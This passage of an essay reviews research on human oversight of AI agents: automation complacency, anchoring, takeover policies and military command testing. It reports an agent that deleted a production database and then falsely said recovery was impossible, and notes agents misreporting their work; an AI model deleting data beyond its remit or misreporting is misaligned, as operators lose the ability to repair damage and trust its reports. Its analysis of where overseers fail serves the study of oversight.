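False summaries can also keep operators who believe them from repairing damage. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a Replit coding agent deleted a production database in July 2025 and then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. These cases support the claim that agents misreport their work, but they don't measure how often operators rely on the reports alone.

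An operator who sees a series of harmless requests can learn to expect another. If the developer starts with no idea how often requests are dangerous, a standard rule in probability gives a 1/(n + 2) chance that the next one is dangerous after n harmless ones. That chance is one in three after the first request and one in twenty-four after the twenty-second. Her growing confidence is reasonable as long as the requests are all of the same kind. But twenty-two safe commands, most of them run on a copy, are poor evidence about a command that deletes the original. She makes a mistake if she extends her confidence to a dangerous request that looks like the others, as a request to run a clean-up script may. The reports of approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues cite are consistent with this effect but do not test for it. Researchers could test for it by comparing how carefully people review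 the same dangerous request after a few harmless ones and after many.

Finished work can make refusing harder. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that something is wrong with the merge and that repairing it later would take ten hours. Her expected loss is half an hour. At step 7 she could test the merge rule against the data in ten minutes, so a check is worthwhile. At step 38 she would have to trace the merge through the converted table and the rewritten code. If that takes an hour, the check takes more time than she can expect it to save, even though her estimate of the risk has not changed. She may also dislike abandoning work simply because it is finished, which psychologists call the sunk cost effect.

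Refusing the deletion would cause the operator almost no trouble, since the old table could stay in place for another week. The burden of refusing deters her only if she thinks it means reopening the whole migration. This route of influence is an inference from how people decide in other settings. Researchers could test it with agents by presenting the same faulty request early in some runs and late in others, while keeping the on-screen information the same.

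### Moving control to before and after the run

If the run can shape the developer's judgement, she could make some of her decisions before it begins. Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight and divide it into specification, runtime and inspection phases.

In the specification phase, the operator writes down the purposes of the work, the limits on what the agent may do, what it should weigh when those limits don't settle a case, and when it must hand back control. For the migration, the developer might forbid any deletion for seven days and require the agent to stop if the number of records changes by more than 0.1%. At runtime, the agent works within these rules. When the count falls by 2.6% at step 21, the run stops and the developer has to decide what the fall means. In the inspection phase, she reads what the agent did and revises the rules for next time. The stopping rule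 lets her notice the problem almost immediately, and the ban on deletion gives her a week to intervene.

Baum and colleagues still allow intervention during the run, but the specification sets out in advance when it should happen. Software outside the agent, such as a monitor that halts the run, can enforce some of the rules even if the agent fails to follow them.

The account is based on meaningful human control, a theory by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. The theory has two conditions. A system meets the tracking condition when it responds to the relevant human reasons, so that it would have behaved differently if those reasons had been different. It meets the tracing condition when at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it.

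An agent can track its operator's narrow reasons while failing to track broader ones. In the migration, the agent responds to the instruction to merge duplicates but not to the developer's broader wish that no customer should lose an account. In Baum and colleagues' example, the agent that handles a researcher's correspondence also declines meetings for her. Each refusal has a good reason, because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. Over a week, however, most of the people it turns away are students seeking supervision, whom the researcher would have wanted to see. Checking the refusals one at a time would not reveal this pattern. The agent's instructions therefore need to include her commitment to students before it starts, and she needs to review many refusals together afterwards.

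Some evidence suggests that rules set before a run could help with many failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists, for each of its 95 failed runs, which controls could have both detected the fault and affected it. Task contracts and scope limits, which are fixed before the run, met both conditions in 64 cases, and human review did in 31. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35, because in most of the others the agent would have followed the same flawed plan or instructions again. These counts are judgements made from transcripts, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place.

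### The operator still has to know what to specify and inspect

The developer would have to know that couples share email addresses before she could think to forbid merging by them, and if she had known that, she could have rejected the plan at step 7. A general rule like the ban on deletion requires less foresight because it works against faults she has not imagined. She can also write it before a long session has tired her. These are advantages over relying on her alertness at step 38.

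But she still has to choose good rules and respond well when they stop the run. A developer who has not done a migration for years might allow the record count to change by 5%, and the agent would then carry on past step 21. Even with the stricter limit, she must decide whether the missing 2.6% were duplicates or customers. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of whom were concerned about losing their understanding of the code they worked on. The survey did not measure any such loss, but if the concern is justified, operators would become worse at specifying rules as well as at monitoring. Eleven of the 21 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, where they would have to judge many steps at once.

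Inspection raises similar problems. In Baum and colleagues' account, the operator reviews logs and the agent's justifications for its choices, so misleading summaries can affect her after the run as well as during it. She must also be able to recognise a bad pattern. Inspection comes too late to prevent the first deletion, although it may prevent the next one.

Baum and colleagues accept part of this objection. They say a deployment that demands so much of an unsupported person will fail in practice even if its design is sound, and they ask for tools that reduce the work and employers who allow time for it. They also warn that written rules and regular inspections can create an illusion of control. They would defer deploying any high-risk system that can't meet their requirements. In their view, the operator must answer for harm within her role even when she was not at fault, because she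 had an earlier chance to take precautions. Holding her answerable identifies someone who owes an explanation, but it doesn't improve the precautions.

The tracing condition has a further weakness if using an agent erodes the operator's understanding. A developer might understand the system well enough when she starts using it but not a year later. Someone would then have to reassess her understanding during use, as they would her other qualifications.

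*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers already begin overseeing coding agents during configuration and planning and continue through verification, using "ad-hoc evolving practices". The study is exploratory and describes what developers do, so it doesn't show whether starting early catches more faults.

### Supervision in military command

The timing condition is harder to meet in military command and control, because an officer may supervise many decisions at once while an adversary sets the pace. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices to identify what they assume about the system under test, including that people can supervise it. Their conditions for supervision largely match the requirements described earlier, but they add that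 the operator must have a manageable number of things to watch.

Richard and colleagues illustrate the problem with a system that continually reassigns tasks as military units change status. The system's output rate determines how many items each officer must monitor. At 60 reassignments an hour, an officer has a minute for each; at 240, she has fifteen seconds. She therefore has the least time per decision when fighting is most intense. Because a high approval rate could reflect either a reliable system or a habit of approving, they recommend recording when and why operators reject a recommendation.

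Two of their other scenarios suggest that an alert officer with enough time could still be misled. In one, a system keeps the picture of the battlefield up to date across changes of watch. It passes on its own inferences along with the original observations without marking which is which, so the relieving officer cannot tell how much of the picture anyone observed. In the other, a system reorders priorities. It may have received new intelligence or misinterpreted the commander's intent, but the output looks the same either way, so the officer could tell which had happened only with access to the reasons for the change. These scenarios are hypothetical.

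Richard and colleagues propose ways to test several other assumptions but do not assess whether people can supervise such systems. That would require studies with human participants, which their review did not cover. It would also require a stable baseline of system performance, because nobody can tell whether an officer relies on a system too much without knowing how reliable it is. The question is urgent in practice because in June 2026 the United States Department of War launched Agent Network, which uses AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised rigorous testing and oversight.

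### When a person should take back control

An operator who cannot watch everything might use recent errors as a signal to step in. Yan and colleagues turn this idea into a mathematical model. It distinguishes two kinds of incident: false beliefs about the project, such as a claim that a file is missing, and invalid actions, such as opening a file at the wrong location. Each incident makes further ones more likely for a while. In simplified form, for a single kind of incident,

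λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − s)

where λ(t) is the rate of incidents at time t, μ is the rate that would exist without any earlier incidents, and the sum runs over the times s of earlier incidents. The function φ gives each one's remaining effect, which fades with age. An agent that misreads a test result may edit the wrong file, and the output of that edit may mislead it again.

Yan and colleagues analysed recorded sessions by coding agents to see whether incidents cluster in this way. In a test on 78 further sessions containing 52 incidents, models that used the history of incidents predicted new ones better than models that did not. A second dataset of 950 agent runs gave a similar result. The researchers call the analyses exploratory, and the incident labels in the coding sessions are provisional.

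In the model, control can then switch between two arrangements. In one, a person directs the work with help from AI and decides how much effort to spend checking. In the other, the AI system works autonomously. Human work, checking and each change of control all have costs, but checking reduces the knock-on effect of earlier errors. Under the best policy, a human takeover becomes more urgent after a cluster of incidents, and control tends to return to the AI system after a quiet period.

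Yan and colleagues evaluated such policies only in simulation. A policy they trained to use the incident history scored better than leaving either the person or the AI system in charge throughout. When the simulation started under AI control, the person was in control 0.9% of the time if past incidents had half their standard effect, 46.4% at the standard effect and 73.6% at one and a half times that effect. Cost mattered about as much. Raising the fixed cost of human work from 75% to 125% of its standard value cut the person's share of the time from 76.0% to 13.7%. In the simulation, then, an employer with high staff costs would rationally leave a fairly error-prone agent alone for most of the day.

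The model sets the rate at which control changes hands but not the exact moment, so it does not represent an emergency stop. If the average wait for a takeover were ten minutes, the chance of a takeover in the four minutes between the switch to the new table and the request to delete the old one would be 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. Yan and colleagues say critical incidents may need an immediate override, which they leave outside the model.

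They also assume that the supervisor sees incidents promptly, so the timing condition allows little time for noticing them. They acknowledge that delays in detection would let incidents build up before a takeover. In the forty-step run, the mistaken merge produces no error message and every test passes. The recorded history would therefore appear free of incidents until after the deletion, and a policy that responds to recorded incidents would be unlikely to bring the developer in before then.

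In the model, the human stays reliable however long the AI system has been in charge. If people become worse supervisors without practice, the model would need to include reliability that falls during autonomous periods and recovers with practice. The best policy might then be to return some work to the developer even when the agent has made no recent errors, so that she can still do it when she has to take over.

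## Laboratory experiments on monitoring automation

Since the early 1990s, psychologists have tested whether people stay reliable when monitoring automated systems. In a typical experiment, participants fly a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer while an automatic system handles some of the instruments. The experimenters schedule the system's failures in advance, then count how many the participants notice or time how quickly they take over.

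### Constant and variable reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulation of this kind in four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. They had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The share that the routine caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

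After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than people using automation with variable reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues call this the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Some people in the constant group had automation that was unreliable throughout, which suggests that constant reliability can reduce checking even when it is low.

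When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. People who missed failures while also steering and managing fuel therefore still had the ability to detect them, but were probably attending to something else. That could be a sensible choice if the manual tasks mattered more. Detection rates alone cannot show whether it was a fault, because they do not establish how often a person with three tasks should look at the monitored instruments.

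### Missed events and wrong instructions

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer aid in a simulated flight task with people who had none. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment of the same design in detail. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight flights of a little over eight minutes. They followed a moving target with a joystick and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. They had ten seconds to respond to a gauge before it returned to normal.

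Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Over the eight flights, the aid was right on 88 of 100 events, silent on six and wrong on six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
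| 6 on which the aid was silent | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The numbers for the silent and wrong events are calculated by subtraction from Skitka's other figures. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Researchers call these misses errors of omission. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, which are called errors of commission. Only one aided student followed none of the six, and almost a quarter followed all of them. The unaided students' near-perfect score on these events is less impressive because they had no wrong instructions to follow.

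The aided group nevertheless did better overall. Skitka and colleagues' summary of the 1999 experiment says that people without the aid out-performed those with it. In the NASA report's figures, that is true for the twelve events on which the aid failed but not for the total. Per event, the aid lowered scores when it failed by about four times as much as it raised them when it was right. If students had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have lowered their total score once it failed on more than about a fifth of events. This calculation treats all events as equally important.

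The table also mixes two ways of scoring. On the silent events, Skitka counted any response, even a wrong one, as a sign that the student had noticed, whereas on ordinary events the student had to press the right button. This may help explain why unaided students scored 97% on the silent events and 82% on the ordinary ones. The difference in scoring doesn't affect the comparison between the groups.

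Aided students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who said afterwards that it let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). These correlations don't show whether the attitude or the way of working came first. The aided students followed the moving target no better than the unaided group and rated the work just as difficult, so the attention they saved had no visible benefit elsewhere. This counts against the argument that people neglect monitoring because they have better uses for their attention.

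Skitka's figures show that having an aid changed what people noticed. Because the figures are totals over all eight flights, they don't show whether people's checking got worse the longer they used the aid. The change after 20 minutes in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on that.

### Taking over after a breakdown

Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied what happens when automation stops and the operator has to decide alone. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions by applying stored rules, and kept different amounts of control over those decisions. After the expert system failed, lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. The loss of awareness depended largely on how much control participants had kept.

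Endsley and Kiris favour a shift from active to passive processing as the explanation for the loss of awareness. Someone who watches a route appear can see the same information as someone who works it out, but does not have to combine it herself. The participants had no second task, so competing work cannot explain the loss.

In the 1993 experiment, by contrast, people with nothing else to do monitored well. A person can spot an out-of-range gauge at a glance, but has to understand the current situation to take over a navigation problem. A developer who closes her email while an agent works may therefore notice more error messages and still be slow to take over the migration.

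### Experts, practice and training

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that experts make these errors as well as beginners. According to the review, simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation bias depends partly on attention, as complacency does, and not only on flaws in how people weigh evidence.

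A second experiment in Skitka's NASA report supports part of this conclusion and qualifies the rest. In it, 144 students flew four flights with the aid, 48 alone and the others in pairs. The experimenters told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and told another group that they had to. They taught a third group about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

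Having a partner did not reduce errors, though the partner had to solve multiplication problems as well as watch instruments. Neither the word "Verify" nor the order to check made a difference. Participants who had the errors explained to them followed fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 among those told that they could check and 3.31 among those told that they must. But the explanation had no effect on errors of omission, which averaged 1.85 out of six across the whole experiment. One possible reason is that a wrong instruction appears on the screen and can remind a trained person to check, while nothing prompts them to check when the aid shows nothing.

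The review is right that training did not prevent automation bias, but training did cut the number of wrong instructions that people followed by about a third, which an employer might well find worthwhile. Because the comparison covers only wrong instructions, we can't tell whether trained participants became better at telling wrong instructions from sound ones or just became more inclined to reject instructions of both kinds.

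### How the cost grows with more automation

Designers want to know how much automation operators can supervise safely. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) conducted a meta-analysis of 18 experiments on this question, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later criticised the meta-analysis in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*.

The degree of automation rises as a machine takes on later stages of a task and as it does more within each stage. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A coding tool might list the files that changed, work out why a test fails, choose a command to fix the problem, or run that command.

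For each experiment, the meta-analysis ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, and used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Tau is +1 if the result always rises with more automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

| Result | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
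| Workload as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Operators with more automation performed better at routine work and worse after a breakdown. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. The meta-analysis found no moderate degree of automation that improved routine performance without some loss of performance after a breakdown.

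The harm seemed to rise sharply when automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. A plausible reason is that operators keep the situation in mind when they choose actions themselves. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a complete breakdown, and Onnasch and Manzey helped run both. The evidence for a sharp rise at this boundary is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the general trend.

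These numbers also don't measure how large the harm is. The method treats two conditions as tied unless they differ significantly, and otherwise records only which did better, so a slight impairment and a disastrous one can produce the same tau. The meta-analysis also treats situation awareness as a broad category, combining direct tests of what operators knew with errors of omission and commission, on the assumption that such errors reveal a loss of awareness. But an operator may know what the gauge shows and still make such an error because she trusts the aid more.

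### The dispute over professional operators

Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis may support predictions about simple work, but they object to applying it to complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students, and in one of those four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. Only one of the four, which tested air traffic controllers, contributed a result for performance after a breakdown. In that experiment, the degree of automation made no difference to that result or any other in the table.

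The remaining evidence from professionals is more mixed than this count suggests. Airline pilots took part in another of the four experiments, which the meta-analysis cites as an example of the trade-off. That experiment contributed no figure for performance after a breakdown, which covers only cases where the automation stops completely and the operator resumes the task by hand. A developer with a coding agent is more likely to meet a different kind of failure, in which the automation keeps running and gives bad advice.

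Jamieson and Skraaning also had their own data from licensed nuclear power plant operators, who worked through complex scenarios in a full-scope simulator of the plant's control room. The experiment compared four levels of automation for operating procedures. More automation had no significant effect on routine performance or workload, and it was associated with better situation awareness, by a margin that Jamieson and Skraaning describe as large. Their table gives no result for operators taking over after the automation fails.

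Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, set out to test the lumberjack effect itself, again with expert operators and realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator. They did not find the predicted trade-offs. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment found no effect of degree of automation (DOA) but did not properly test the lumberjack effect. They argued that features of the simulation, the measures and the results limit what anyone can conclude from the experiment.

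The nuclear operators' earlier results illustrate how both sides could be partly right. According to the lumberjack effect, people who gain more from automation also lose more when it fails. If more automation neither improves the operators' work nor lightens it, they may have little reason to rely on it more, and so little to lose when it stops. An experiment with that result provides little evidence about operators who do gain from automation. But the model also predicts the gain, so if more automation brings professionals no measurable benefit in a realistic control room, that counts against using the model to design control rooms, which is Jamieson and Skraaning's main complaint.

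Their results are good evidence that more automation does not always reduce situation awareness among professionals. They are weaker evidence that it has no hidden drawbacks, because a study can miss a real difference, especially when few experts are available to take part. The meta-analysis covers many more experiments, but most of its participants were students doing tasks they had only just learned. Expertise could plausibly matter, since a licensed operator already knows how the plant behaves, while a student has to learn it from the display.

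Jamieson and Skraaning compared degrees of automation, and operators can be equally complacent at every degree. Their findings therefore do not contradict the 2010 review's conclusion that experts show complacency and automation bias.

A deeper objection is that automation may not fit on a single scale. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had defined fixed levels of automation for their pilots. Several of the airlines gave these up because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't form a simple hierarchy. A coding agent that edits files freely, asks before it runs a script and leaves deletions to the developer could be just as hard to place on a scale. The meta-analysis avoided the problem by including only experiments in which one system clearly had more automation than the other, but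 real products will often be harder to rank.

Partly automated driving gives operators far more exposure to automation than a laboratory flight does, but findings about it also conflict. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, conducted a meta-analysis because earlier studies disagreed. For instance, some found a marked increase in glances away from the road, and others did not. Some found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found a workload similar to that of manual driving.

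### From simulated gauges to AI agents

An agent that plans and runs commands both selects actions and carries them out, so it is past the point where the meta-analysis found the sharpest losses. The divided-attention result probably transfers too, since a developer who approves an agent's commands often has other work open. Skitka's students followed wrong instructions even with accurate gauges on the same screen, so developers seem unlikely to reliably open a log to check a summary that looks fine.

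The students knew every kind of event that could occur and which button to press for each, and they could settle any doubt by checking an instrument that was never wrong. The developer judging the merge has neither advantage, so the laboratory miss rates may be too low for work with agents. But the students were flying an imaginary aircraft for course credit, and they had less reason to be careful than someone whose customers will lose their accounts if she misses an error.

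In the flight task, an overlooked gauge reset itself after ten seconds, and the next event was unrelated. In a long agent run, a mistake at step 7 can change what the agent does at step 20 and what its operator believes by step 38. Laboratory miss rates for separate events therefore can't simply be multiplied to predict the outcome of such a run.

The experimenters also controlled how reliable the automation was. An agent's reliability is harder to determine because, as Richard and colleagues point out, an agent that retains memory changes from one week to the next, even if nobody announces it. Variation in reliability kept operators alert in the 1993 experiment, where it occurred every ten minutes and participants could see the effect on their instruments. An agent's changes may not have this effect. If an agent gradually becomes worse at one unusual kind of task, its operator may see no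 sign of it for months.

The experiments differ from real supervisory work most in how long they last. The sessions in the 1993 experiment lasted two hours in total, and Skitka's eight flights a little over one. Lapses of attention can appear within that time, but skill decay takes far longer, as does learning where a particular system tends to fail. Skitka's students had practised the full task for ten minutes before their first flight, so they had no expertise to lose.

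## Experiments on how a system's outputs change the judgement of the people checking them

An operator can read everything an agent shows her and still approve a bad action, because the agent's earlier outputs have changed what she counts as bad. Paying closer attention would not help her. At step 21 of the migration, the developer might open the log, see that 1,300 records are gone, and see no problem because every earlier migration by the same agent also lost a few per cent.

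Experiments on how a system's outputs change people's judgement mostly use short tasks in which people take advice rather than supervise. Someone taking advice wants the right answer and may reasonably accept one from a source that knows more than she does, whereas a supervisor has to catch the source's mistakes.

### How far a displayed answer pulls people

Anchoring occurs when seeing an answer draws people's own judgement towards it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) measured how much wrong answers influenced people in a simulated medical task. Participants looked at images of dark and light cells and decided whether each showed a fictitious disease, which depended only on which colour was more common. Some participants also saw a label above each image giving a made-up AI system's recommendation. The system was right about most images but always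 wrong about those with 40% dark cells and 60% light.

In the third experiment, with 197 participants, one group classified 40 images alone and then 40 with recommendations. Their error rate on the critical images rose from 7% to 37%, while on every other kind of image it stayed at 4% or below. They had just done the task well alone, so the wrong labels probably account for most of the rise. But some participants may have copied the label without looking at the cells, which would be a lapse of attention rather than a change of judgement.

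In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), participants saw twelve faces for half a second and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. They then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. When the system disagreed with them, they changed their answer on 32.7% of trials. In a separate experiment, people who were shown no other answer changed theirs on about 4% of trials.

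Switching may have been reasonable, since the system was right about 66% of the time, compared with 63% for the people whose answers it had learned from. Giving way on a third of disagreements is quite moderate for someone taking advice, but it could weaken supervision, because a supervisor would sometimes withdraw a correct objection.

Neither experiment presented the same items in both orders, so we can't tell from them how much difference it makes to see the system's answer first.

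### Errors that remain after the system is gone

Vicente and Matute also tested whether people keep making a system's errors after it is switched off. In their second experiment, 100 people classified 60 images with the AI system's recommendations while 99 worked alone, and then everyone classified 25 images alone. In the third, a group that had started with recommendations continued without them. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated the test with 243 people, this time using a system that was wrong about images with 60% dark cells.

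| Experiment | Errors on the critical images with the system on | Errors after it was switched off | Errors by people who had not used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| 2023, third | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, third (no warning given) | 35% | 24% | 6% |

Between a little under half and nearly nine tenths of the extra errors remained. In the 2026 experiment, people warned that AI systems can be wrong had a lower error rate afterwards (15%) than those who were not warned, but the difference was not statistically significant.

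Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have needed time to start looking carefully again, or may have learned the system's rule. The second explanation is favoured by results on five images shown after the system was off, which had equal numbers of dark and light cells and so no right answer. In the second experiment, people who had used the system classified an average of 2.91 of the five in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.15 for those who had not. Inattention alone would have given them no reason to lean that way.

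Most participants noticed that the system made mistakes (about 81% in the third experiment of 2023). In the first experiment of 2026, people who were told nothing about the system's accuracy estimated its error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, but still accepted many of its wrong recommendations. Evidently, people can know roughly how often a system fails without knowing which of its answers to reject.

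As in supervision, participants could override every recommendation and had the evidence in front of them, but nobody had asked them to look for the system's errors. The extra errors occurred almost entirely on the kind of image that the system got wrong. If the effect carries over to supervisors, a person who had worked with the system would therefore be a poor choice to check it, but might still check a different system well. Ghanem's formula describes this overlap between the machine's errors and the checker's, which here arose from exposure to the system, at least in a simple task.

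Vicente and Matute write that biased recommendations can influence behaviour "in the long term", but their experiments don't establish that. The unaided images came later in the same session, and similar sessions in the 2026 paper took only about 13 or 14 minutes, so the error might have disappeared by the next morning. Vicente and Matute also cite a case study from outside the laboratory by Kwong and colleagues, who reported that a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. The clinicians had apparently guessed the model's criteria. A case study cannot rule out other causes, but this one concerns professionals in their own field.

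### Drift in people's own first answers

In Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, the AI system's bias came from people. Fifty participants each judged 100 sets of faces, exactly half of which were more sad than happy, and called 53% of the sets sad. The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, which classified 65% of new sets as sad.

The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on almost perfectly accurate labels with a three-point bias towards "sad", it reproduced the bias without exaggerating it. Trained on random labels with the same bias, it called every set sad, because the more common label is always the best guess when labels carry no information about the faces.

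Fifty new people then worked with the biased network for 300 trials, giving a first answer on each trial before seeing the network's. Working alone beforehand, they had called 49.9% of the sets sad. In the last of six blocks with the network, they called 61.4% sad in their first answers. Other groups saw people's answers instead, or were misled about whose answers they were seeing.

| Source of the second answer | What participants believed it was | Switched when it disagreed | First answers of "sad", first to last block |
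|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | AI system | 32.7% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| AI system | Person | 16.8% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People | AI system | 31.8% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People | Person | 11.3% | No significant change |

Believing that another person's answer came from an AI system made people nearly three times as likely to switch to it. Their first answers drifted most when the answers they were shown came from an AI system and were labelled that way.

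In signal detection theory terms, the drift looks like a change of criterion, since people came to call a set sad on weaker evidence. Participants were giving a first opinion and considering a second, not supervising the network. But the same drift would harm a supervisor, who notices a fault when her own judgement differs from the system's output. As her judgement moves towards the system's, she has fewer occasions to object. Participants' answers drifted even though they always answered first, which designers sometimes propose as a protection for operators.

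Glickman and Sharot's experiment ran only part of the feedback loop they describe. Human answers trained a network, and the network then influenced other people. They did not train a new network on the second group's answers to see whether the bias grew again. The loop that Mitchell and colleagues propose, in which tired operators' approvals shape the next agent, depends on that step. Glickman and Sharot also do not establish how long the drift lasts.

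Mere exposure to a system's outputs also had an effect. In another of their experiments, participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after viewing images of financial managers from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. White men appeared in 85% of the images. Participants chose White men 32.4% of the time before seeing the images and 38.2% afterwards. There was no increase in a control group that saw abstract patterns instead. The participants were neither supervising a system nor taking its advice, so of these experiments, this one least resembles fault detection. But it suggests that a system can shift people's expectations without recommending anything.

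### Learning from an accurate system

People also learn from systems that are right. In Glickman and Sharot's second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots on a screen went from left to right. They first did a block of trials alone, then worked with three algorithms for 30 trials each, again giving their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's. One algorithm was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 points on average, and one made large errors in both directions.

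With the accurate algorithm, the average error in people's own estimates fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. With the biased algorithm, their average overestimate rose from 0.6 points to 2.7. In follow-up experiments, each with 50 people who used a single algorithm for five blocks, the average error fell by 3.6 points with the accurate algorithm, and the average overestimate reached 5.0 points with the biased one. Both effects grew over time. General practice does not explain the improvement, because people's errors did not fall reliably with the other two algorithms.

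This result counts against any general claim that using an AI system makes judgement worse. People's estimates moved towards the answers the system consistently gave, by about the same relative amount whether those answers were right or wrong. Vicente and Matute's experiments had little room to detect an improvement in judgement, because people working alone already classified nearly every image correctly.

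However, this benefit may not extend to supervision. The correct algorithm worked as a tutor because it showed the right answer after every trial, but it made no errors for a supervisor to catch. Real systems are usually right and occasionally wrong, so a supervisor would have to learn from their correct outputs without also learning their mistakes. Participants in Vicente and Matute's experiment learned the mistakes of a system that was right on 83% of images.

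The improvement also appeared while people were still using the algorithm, though in answers they gave before seeing the algorithm's answers. The experiment doesn't show whether the improvement would have remained a week later without the algorithm.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

A supervisor who can't tell whether a command is safe should say so and hold the command back. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less likely to admit that they can't tell. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them decline to answer any question. They chose details that a language model was likely to get wrong, and the model they used almost always got them wrong.

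In one experiment with 310 people, those without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, while those who could ask for AI advice declined 3% of the time. In a later experiment where the advice appeared automatically, people declined 1% of the time, compared with 35% without advice.

Another experiment, with 812 people, also recorded confidence. In the groups with no money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it, but the share of correct answers was 28% without AI and 10% with it. Other groups gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. When AI was available, these groups asked it for advice less often than those with no money at stake and were right 17% of the time, but they still almost never declined to answer.

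Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI may change the threshold at which people decide they know enough to answer. Their confidence figures also fit a simpler explanation, in which the threshold stays the same and the advice raises people's confidence above it. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the threshold has dropped, a supervisor might need stricter rules about when to approve, but if the advice has inflated her confidence, she needs a reason to doubt the advice.

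The researchers also argue that sensible delegation cannot explain the result, because the advice was usually wrong. This argument holds only if people know the advice is wrong. Someone who expects a language model to know about films has a fair reason to use its answer. The experiments therefore show that people lose useful caution when given a misleading source, but not that they are irrational to do so. An operator would be in a similar position if an agent explained an unfamiliar command fluently but incorrectly. Without the explanation, she might have asked a colleague about the command, but after reading it she approves the command.

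### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over a defined part of a task and keeps control of the rest. In three experiments, 1,372 people solved reasoning problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions tend to prompt a wrong answer that feels right. Some participants could choose to consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give right answers to some questions and wrong answers to others.

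People with access to the chatbot consulted it on more than half of the trials. In the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Time pressure and payment with feedback on each question both changed overall performance, but neither removed this pattern. Using the chatbot also raised people's confidence, even when they answered wrongly. Kyle Orland's Ars Technica article *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* reports that participants accepted faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time.

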